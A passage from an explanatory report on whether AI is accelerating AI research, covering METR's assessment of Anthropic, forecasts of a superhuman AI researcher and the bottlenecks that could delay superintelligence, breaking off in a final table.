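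The claim that AI teams avoid the limits of human groups holds best for problems with many possible approaches and a reliable way to recognize success. If attempts are independent, ten times as many agents will find a solution about ten times as fast on average, until the length of a single attempt becomes the limit. When work divides naturally but is hard to check, as in financial analysis, small teams can do much better than one agent, but they need someone to combine the parts and take responsibility for the result. When each step depends on the last, adding agents can make results worse, and progress requires a better or faster model.

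AI research includes all three kinds of work. Thousands of agents could test small changes to a training method and keep those that improve a score. It is harder to check whether the score measures anything useful, and no one can build on the result of a large experiment until it finishes. Forecasters would expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI too soon if they assumed that all AI research divides as well as the search for a proof, and too late if they applied the Minecraft results to the whole field.

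## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. If a better model speeds up research, the next improvement comes sooner and speeds up research again. If this feedback loop is strong enough, superintelligence would follow human-level AI much sooner than the roughly 24 years that the surveyed researchers' forecasts imply. The loop could also bring human-level AI forward, because AI can speed up research while people still do much of the work.

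AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI's research work speeds up AI progress relative to its historical rate. Most of the evidence about it comes from one company, Anthropic, and forecasters disagree about how to interpret that evidence.

### The feedback loop

Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips stays the same. The company can then improve its models only through better software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more out of each chip. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research per month.

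Discoveries also get harder to make. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort yields r doublings of software efficiency. If the first doubling of effort takes 12 months at the starting pace, the second would take 24 months at that pace and the third 48. The table shows how long each doubling of effort takes if the pace of research rises after each one.

| Round | Work needed, at the starting pace | Pace if r = 1.5 | Time taken | Pace if r = 0.5 | Time taken |
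|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1× | 12 months | 1× | 12 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 2.8× | 8.5 months | 1.4× | 17 months |
| 3 | 48 months | 8× | 6 months | 2× | 24 months |

Each round needs twice as much work as the one before, but research becomes 2^r times as fast, so each round takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the rounds get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is 1, every round takes a year. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but each round takes longer, so any lasting acceleration has to come from something else, such as more chips.

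With r at 1.5, the model predicts infinitely many rounds within about 41 months, which is impossible. Software efficiency must have some upper limit, and r would probably fall as researchers approached it, so the model can show whether an intelligence explosion would start but not how far it would go.

The table also assumes that doubling AI labor doubles research effort. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the loop into three stages: a more capable model supplies more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. The second stage is weaker if copies of a model repeat one another's work (the parallelization penalty) or have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. If doubling the labor raised research effort by only half a doubling, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

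### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small team from METR worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Over those 11 weeks, the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

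| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Same index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1–2.9× |
| Same index, including other companies' models | 1.4× |

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic's models gained nearly as much in one year as they would have in two at the old rate. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

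The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same pace before and after. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend. However, scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching the maximum, which makes differences between its newest models harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same difficulty with public models.

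METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

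Outsiders can't check most of this. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for the 80% guess. Anyone who accepts that guess is therefore trusting METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that this is not ideal.

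There are some reasons to trust this evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. However, Anthropic supplied all the internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to appear to be progressing quickly. It also had a motive to appear cautious, since its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down.

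Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up from AI was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company called the speed-up considerable but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. The two estimates are not independent, since both rest on Anthropic's data.

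### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

Within a week, the AI Futures Project had used METR's estimate to revise its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a twofold pace, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, implies an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. Taking 80% of one doubling gives nearly the same number:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

This was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It was also unlikely according to the group's own forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, which simulates how automating research changes the pace of AI progress. Each forecaster gives a range for each of the model's many uncertain inputs, such as how much each improvement in AI adds to research, and the model produces a spread of possible futures. Even with the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, the model's estimated chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November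 2026 was less than 4%.

The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. They compared the result with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
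| Trend in how much each index point adds to software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far AI has automated Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Simple model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The straight-line method doesn't assume that AI will speed up research any further, so its forecast depends less on the feedback loop than it first appears to. It projects that AI will reach the milestone by the end of 2027 if Anthropic's recent pace continues. Davidson's model, by contrast, assumes that the loop is strong enough to accelerate without more chips, which is the point in dispute.

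All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest influence on these dates.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the six rows use data from Anthropic and several use the same estimate of recent progress. Filtering the AI Futures Model is also risky. If a model gives less than a 4% chance to an outcome that then seems to occur, the model may be badly wrong, and the few futures that match the outcome may match for the wrong reasons. The forecasters examined several possible errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

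The measurement could be wrong instead. METR would not have been surprised by a total pace of 1.3. If AI's share were still 80%, AI would then have sped up research by a factor of only about 1.2. A forecaster who trusted the model should therefore suspect that the true figure is below 1.7. Before METR published its report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

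### Cotra's extrapolation

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps how much more is needed. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate the progress that comes from better software from the progress that comes from training on more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power. If each used to contribute half of the progress, computing power still contributes 0.5, so software's contribution must triple from 0.5 to 1.5 for the total to rise from 1 to 2. If software used to contribute two-thirds, its contribution must become 2.5 times as large. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about METR's figures.

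Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally,

software progress = √(labor × computing power)

If the computing power for experiments grows at its usual rate, doubling software progress takes 4 times as much effective labor, and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up the easier improvements sooner, so they need still more labor to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive, though she considers this very uncertain. Each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

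The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.4-fold, and software had previously contributed half of progress, software progress would need to be 1.8 times as fast as before. The first two steps would then require about 3.2 times as much labor (1.8²) instead of 9 times as much.

Cotra argues that better AI will speed up researchers further, so the gains could compound. If they do, she writes, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. One version of the AI Futures Project's forecast shows how compounding leads to such early dates. It assumes that AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI in May 2026, and 1.7 times as fast in November. The added speed grows from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in those six months. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would be 3.5 times as fast as without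 AI by May 2027 and nearly 10 times as fast by November 2027.

However, a trend drawn through two uncertain estimates is weak evidence. If the acceleration in May 2026 had been 1.4 instead of 1.2, the added part would have grown only 1.75-fold in six months, and progress would run about three times as fast by November 2027 instead of ten. Nobody knows how much progress remains before superintelligence, so even a tenfold pace wouldn't tell us when it will arrive.

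### What researchers report about their own productivity

Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported figure reached 12 in October 2026. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the wording was a problem, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about how much AI speeds up people's work. People tend to overestimate the speedup.

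Records of finished work avoid that problem but can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR used the figure to estimate the effect on research as a whole, assuming that each line was as useful as before (Kwa, 2026). He applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The gain could still be far below eightfold, because people use more code on each project when code is easier to produce. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

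Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, later decided that the staff reports were implausible. In Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he tests them by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. His calculation uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

His figures also fit a parallelization penalty under which output grows with the square root of headcount. If AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, the figure he used in his earlier analysis, one researcher in 49 could match the whole staff working without AI, because √49 = 7. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. By the same reasoning, it should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing power to losing those models. Tadepalli suspects that few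 people at Anthropic would agree to either trade. With the twelvefold gain from the Slack polls, the company could do without more than 99% of its researchers.

OpenAI had asked its own researchers a question of this kind. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the same model, these answers imply that the newer AI makes a researcher about 1.3 times as fast:

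from computing power: (1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 1.34

from headcount: √(1 / 0.6) ≈ 1.29

If software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, a gain of this size speeds up overall progress by only about 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The survey compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided. If GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total gain would be about twofold. For the total to reach sevenfold, GPT-5.2 would have to have made them more than five times as fast by itself, which few people claimed. The survey also covers another company, whose researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do. And researchers who have never worked with 40% fewer colleagues may be as bad at judging that trade as at judging a speed-up. Still, the survey shows that the form of the question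 can change the answer about fivefold, so an estimate that rests on the Slack polls is fragile.

### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but companies also use many chips for smaller experiments. Cotra's calculation assumes that this use grew at its usual rate. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test them.

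In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computing power and changing nothing else makes overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. If software accounts for two-thirds of progress, the calculation is

1 + ⅔ × (2^0.45 − 1) ≈ 1.24

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) divides the credit for the acceleration between AI and computing power. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also increases experimental computing power K-fold, software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the increase and computing power 45%. Applying these shares to METR's figure of 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to computing power.

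The difference has a large effect on the AI-attributable acceleration:

| Total pace | If AI caused 80% of the acceleration | If AI caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 2× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 3× | 2.4× | 1.6× |

With Tadepalli's share and METR's central estimate of the pace, the acceleration due to AI is about 1.4, a little above what Greenblatt had expected.

This argument's weakest point is its assumption that more computing power is available at a constant cost. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli concedes that a steeply rising cost would shift credit back to AI. To restore METR's 80%, the cost of additional computing power would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. He also points to remarks by Anthropic's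 staff. One researcher told METR that code no longer held the work back and that only ideas and computing power did.

It is also debatable how to count chips that a company adds to its experiments because AI has made its researchers more productive. The company would have had less reason to add them without AI, so AI is partly responsible for their effect. This makes the 44% figure too low as an explanation of the past year. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting next year. Once a company has moved most of its chips to experiments, its experimental computing power can grow only as fast as it acquires more chips, which AI can't produce directly as it does code.

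METR expected no significant bottleneck in experimental computing power over the next 12 months. Tadepalli agrees, but thinks this is because Anthropic can still shift more chips to research. Some economists have argued that extra research labor would achieve almost nothing unless computing power grew as quickly. Davidson considers that view refuted because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while, as he understands it, only labor grew faster than before. The refutation is much weaker if Tadepalli is right that experimental computing power also grew faster than before. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing how much computing power it used for experiments each quarter. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it has begun to release figures on how it divides its computing power.

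### Evidence from other companies

If AI assistance is the main reason for Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with similar AI should be accelerating too. After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared the companies' public models on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong. The writer notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

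Anthropic may therefore have received the same one-time benefit from training models to reason, only later. This would explain why each company sped up once and then appeared to hold a fairly steady pace. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. But METR's 80% refers to the acceleration that remained a year later, and METR's reasons are in the redacted evidence. In 2027, Anthropic's pace would stay level or fade if the benefit was one-time, but would rise further if a feedback loop was strengthening.

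Google DeepMind's experience is the clearest evidence against a large industry-wide speedup. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. Tadepalli thinks Google's results on automating research are closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic.

So a company can automate parts of its AI research without significantly speeding up the whole. Perhaps its researchers were waiting for experiments to finish, or needed the extra help just to keep pace as improvements became harder to find. Google may also have been some months behind Anthropic in the quality of its internal models. Tadepalli agrees that Google's internal models are probably still behind, but points out that by November its newest public models had roughly caught up with its rivals'.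 He argues that if better internal AI were now decisive, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Google has large resources of other kinds and the size of the gap between the companies' internal models is not public.

### Faster research and an intelligence explosion

Davidson separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and he moved strongly toward that view. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also expected automation soon. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in May before METR began its assessment, he estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028.

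The other conclusion is that progress will keep accelerating after automation until it produces superintelligence. Davidson changed his view of this only moderately, because METR's findings affect the three stages of the loop to different degrees. A moderate increase in the capability of Anthropic's models seems to have added a great deal of research labor, so the first stage looks much stronger than he had thought. The second looks somewhat stronger, although a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. He changed his view of the third stage only a little. If AI labor did not cause the recent acceleration, however, the third stage must explain more of it, because the same amount of research would be producing more progress than before. He thinks the loop could still fall on either side of the threshold, and he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

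Even below the threshold, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. If that speedup applied to the whole 24-year wait between HLMI and superintelligence, the wait would shrink to 8 to 12 years. Combined with the surveyed researchers' date of 2047 for HLMI, that would put superintelligence between 2055 and 2059, or earlier if AI took over AI research before 2047.

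## What could delay superintelligence after AI research is automated

AI research is a small part of cognitive work. To be superintelligent, a superhuman AI researcher would also have to outdo the best lawyers, diplomats and chemists by a wide margin. The fastest forecasts still allow little time between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will also arrive before 2028. They report that Tom Davidson's simple model puts superintelligence about a year away if better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating.

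The AI Futures Model assumes that getting from automated AI research to mastery of everything else takes more AI research, done by ever better researchers. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually reject this assumption. METR's findings at Anthropic concern only AI research, so they could imply that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive much sooner without implying that superintelligence will follow it more quickly.

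Even prominent skeptics now take a short gap seriously. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who had earlier put AGI decades away. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects fast progress before then. He thinks that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

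### Work without quick feedback

Training that rewards successful attempts works best when a computer can check each attempt quickly, as it can with a proof or a program. Nobody can tell for years whether a merger was wise, and by then many other things have affected the result. Records of such decisions are also scarce and often private. AI could therefore master AI research, where most experiments end in a score, well before it could outdo the best executives or negotiators. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it.

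Dwarkesh Patel sees AI research as much like mathematics, because researchers can check results and make many discoveries through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighboring fields. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) quotes Patel's argument that wherever AI could practice on checkable problems, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. This is a good reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher soon, but a weaker reason to expect superintelligence shortly afterward, because much of the remaining work is hard to check.

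A better reply is that superhuman AI researchers could look for ways to train AI with less feedback. People learn to judge mergers from a few dozen cases and a lot of reading, which shows that learning from little feedback is possible. Getting AI to do the same is an AI research problem. The researchers would still need some real outcomes to test whether a new method had made a model a better negotiator, but testing a skill takes far fewer examples than teaching it by trial and error.

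There is some evidence that AI performs much worse on messy work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) compared the time horizons implied by benchmark trends, at 80% success, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If horizons on real research work doubled every four months, as those on METR's tasks recently have, they would reach today's benchmark figure in about 20 months. But Naam finds the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. At one doubling every eight months, reaching today's benchmark figure would take more than three years. The companies' figures also depend on which tasks employees give to AI and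 how well they describe those tasks, so the figures may understate what the models can do.

These figures come from AI research, so they are most relevant to when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. But if AI lags this far on the messy parts of AI research, which its developers know well, it probably lags at least as far in fields they know less well.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that people will remain essential even after AI can do every task that people can define. In a note on figures Anthropic published about its own automation, he predicts that people will do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. In Anthropic's figures, the highest level of automation, which he takes to mean full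 autonomy on a task, still stood at 0%.

If Narayanan is right, the superhuman AI researcher will arrive later than Lifland and colleagues expect, because a company would not choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers while people were still doing something essential. Once a company did prefer the AI researchers, they would already be handling the work between tasks in at least one field. That would weaken the case that such work will hold AI back in other fields, although an AI that can handle it in a research project may lack the knowledge to do so in a hospital.

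### Slow experiments

In some fields, progress depends on physical events that better thinking can't hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI labor will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and fields such as particle physics and drug development the least. If waiting takes up a share w of a project and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole project becomes

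1 / [w + (1 − w) / s]

times as fast. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them spent on trials and laboratory work. With thinking 100 times as fast, it still takes just over eight years, a speedup of only 1.25. An AI research project that spends 40% of its time waiting for computers would become about 2.5 times as fast.

Better researchers can also reduce the waiting time. They might choose more informative experiments, run several at once, or replace some with simulations. If they halved the waiting time in the drug project, the project would take about four years instead of eight.

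Slow experiments delay discoveries more than they delay superintelligence. An AI could surpass every living chemist at interpreting evidence and planning experiments before it discovered a new drug, because human chemists have to wait for results too. Slow experiments delay superintelligence more in skills that people learn mainly by handling materials and seeing what happens, and never write down what they learn.

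Even if AI does all the work, building a better model takes time for training and testing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the "generation time" is the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. The paper shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

A minimum generation time can prevent infinite growth while still allowing very fast growth. In the earlier model of the feedback loop with r at 1.5, the first round takes 12 months, each round makes software about 2.8 times as efficient, and infinitely many rounds fit into about 41 months. If no round can take less than three months, the rounds stop getting shorter after the fifth, nearly three years in. From then on, four rounds a year multiply software efficiency by more than 60 each year. Training and testing times are therefore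 much stronger evidence against superintelligence within hours of automating AI research than against superintelligence within a year or two.

### Chips, power and diminishing returns

A data center needs processors, memory chips and electricity, and whichever is scarcest limits how much AI it can run. Factories and power plants take years to build, so a superhuman AI researcher that arrived in 2027 would have to spend its first year or so working mostly with hardware that companies had already ordered.

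Hardware has contributed a great deal to recent progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given result threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied about 42% of the combined growth:

ln(3) / [ln(3) + ln(4.5)] ≈ 0.42

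If training computation stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to maintain the old pace of AI progress. The size of the AI workforce depends less on new chips. The paper estimated that this workforce was growing 25-fold a year, based on a 2.5-fold increase in computing power and a tenfold improvement in how efficiently models run. With no new chips, the same efficiency gains would still multiply the workforce by ten each year, although companies would find them harder to achieve without more chips for testing.

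Longer-term limits on computation matter mainly if the gap between automated research and superintelligence is long. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they would use up the 10,000-fold growth described as possible in the same paper in about six years, around 2031. Superintelligence could arrive before then if it follows automated research within a year or two, but if it takes longer, growth in computation could slow first and delay it further.

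Naam thinks diminishing returns would hold AI back even with plenty of hardware. In Noahpinion's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he argued that improving AI gets harder at every step and that AI contributes too little to its own improvement to make up for this. He tentatively estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Naam (2026) adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face these diminishing returns. In his view, running more agents mostly solves problems sooner and does much less to make harder problems solvable.

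He supports this with figures from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. On average, each doubling of tokens came with about 7% more experiments. The comparison may make AI look less useful than it is, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run. Tokens spent on choosing and designing better experiments would improve research without increasing the number of experiments.

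The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas use spending data to reach a conclusion close to Naam's. In Smith's summary, they find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more than the last and new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition.

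Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. METR's November report weakened that argument considerably, and Mowshowitz reads the report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But it covers one company during a period when AI was doing only part of the research. Returns could still diminish after AI researchers had made the easier improvements. According to Naam, Anthropic had also said publicly that it needed better AI just to maintain its pace. If that remains true after automation, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher and still need several years to reach superintelligence.

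### Uneven reliability

AI can solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades and still miscount coffee mugs in a picture. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this unevenness for Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that are easy for most people. The questions involve, for example, counting the mugs at the front of an image that have no steam rising from them, or naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

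The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text or symbols.

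The test overstates how often AI fails at ordinary easy tasks, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. It also covers only single answers, whereas small error rates do the most damage in long tasks. If an agent must complete 100 steps and gets each one right 97% of the time, its chance of finishing without an error is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

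If an AI agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, it has about a 5% chance of completing a 100-step project without an uncorrected error (0.97¹⁰⁰). If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance rises to 74% (0.997¹⁰⁰). Success on long projects therefore depends heavily on how well the agent checks its work, and it may not notice an error that comes from misreading an image.

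Kelly and colleagues also found that the five best models could answer at least one question in every group when given several tries. So these models mostly have the necessary abilities but don't use them reliably, which seems easier to fix than a missing ability. The test's questions have definite answers, so automated researchers could quickly see whether a change to a model had helped. Uneven reliability therefore seems likely to cause a shorter delay than the lack of feedback in business or diplomacy, where it is hard even to measure how often AI fails.

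Whether an AI that makes such errors counts as superintelligent depends on how strictly one reads "virtually all cognitive work". An AI that far surpassed every scientist but sometimes misread a sign would probably qualify. The case for calling it superintelligent would be weaker if it made the same kind of mistake with medical scans or circuit diagrams.

### A deliberate slowdown

Most forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon assume no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues make this assumption, but in the same post they urge companies to slow down. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano also wants a pause, to last until alignment and security are much better. If either succeeds, superintelligence will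 arrive later than these forecasts predict, but this will not make them wrong, since they assume no slowdown.

Companies and governments may be more likely to act if they agree in advance on what should prompt them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans that assume long timelines if, for example, AI automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold that is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. The company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

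Narayanan considers fully autonomous self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computation a company uses or the arrival of superintelligence. A rule requiring people to approve each new generation of models would directly slow the feedback loop. The proportional delay would be greatest when AI develops new generations quickly, since a two-week review adds little to a year-long development cycle but more than doubles a ten-day one.

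Rivalry makes a long slowdown difficult. A company that stops alone may lose its lead, and the United States and China would each worry that the other was continuing in secret. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if safe development might require a global treaty.

A pause might also delay superintelligence by less than the length of the pause. If the computing power available to run AI kept growing 2.5-fold a year during a two-year pause, companies would resume with about six times as much (2.5²). To prevent this, an agreement would have to limit chip production as well as model training.

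### Capability and use

Slow adoption would not by itself delay superintelligence, though it is a common reason to doubt that AI will soon transform society. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then rapidly transform the world. Someone who expects slow adoption can reject the third claim and still accept the first two.

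Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are best known for comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming independent actors (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that "normal" does not mean mundane, and that disappointment with a model such as GPT-5 is a poor reason to adopt their view. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model does little to refute it. Their argument is about how AI will affect the world, and Narayanan's newer argument about the work between tasks bears more directly on when superintelligence will arrive.

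In another post on Noahpinion, Smith writes that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here" but that the world has changed little. Few forecasters would agree that it is here, since AI companies still rely on human researchers. Still, ordinary life is a poor guide to what AI can do, because a company could have a superintelligent AI for months while hospitals were still negotiating contracts for an older model.

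Slow adoption could still delay advances in AI capability indirectly. AI companies pay for chips partly with revenue from customers, so weak demand would eventually leave them with fewer chips. Slower adoption in places like hospitals and law firms would also produce fewer records of what succeeded there, and developers lack this kind of data for work without quick feedback. These effects would take years to matter, so they would cause more delay if the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence were already long.

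### From automated research to superintelligence in a year

The length of the gap matters as much as the date for automated research. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027, and wants the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028. For simplicity, assume that the superhuman AI researcher arrives at the very end of 2027 if it arrives by then, and that superintelligence is equally likely to follow in each later month in which it has not yet arrived. If the median gap is m years, the chance is

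0.6 × [1 − 0.5^(1/m)]

The last column of the table adds a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that prevents superintelligence during 2028.

| Median gap | Chance that superintelligence follows within a year | Chance of superintelligence by end of 2028 | With a 30% chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
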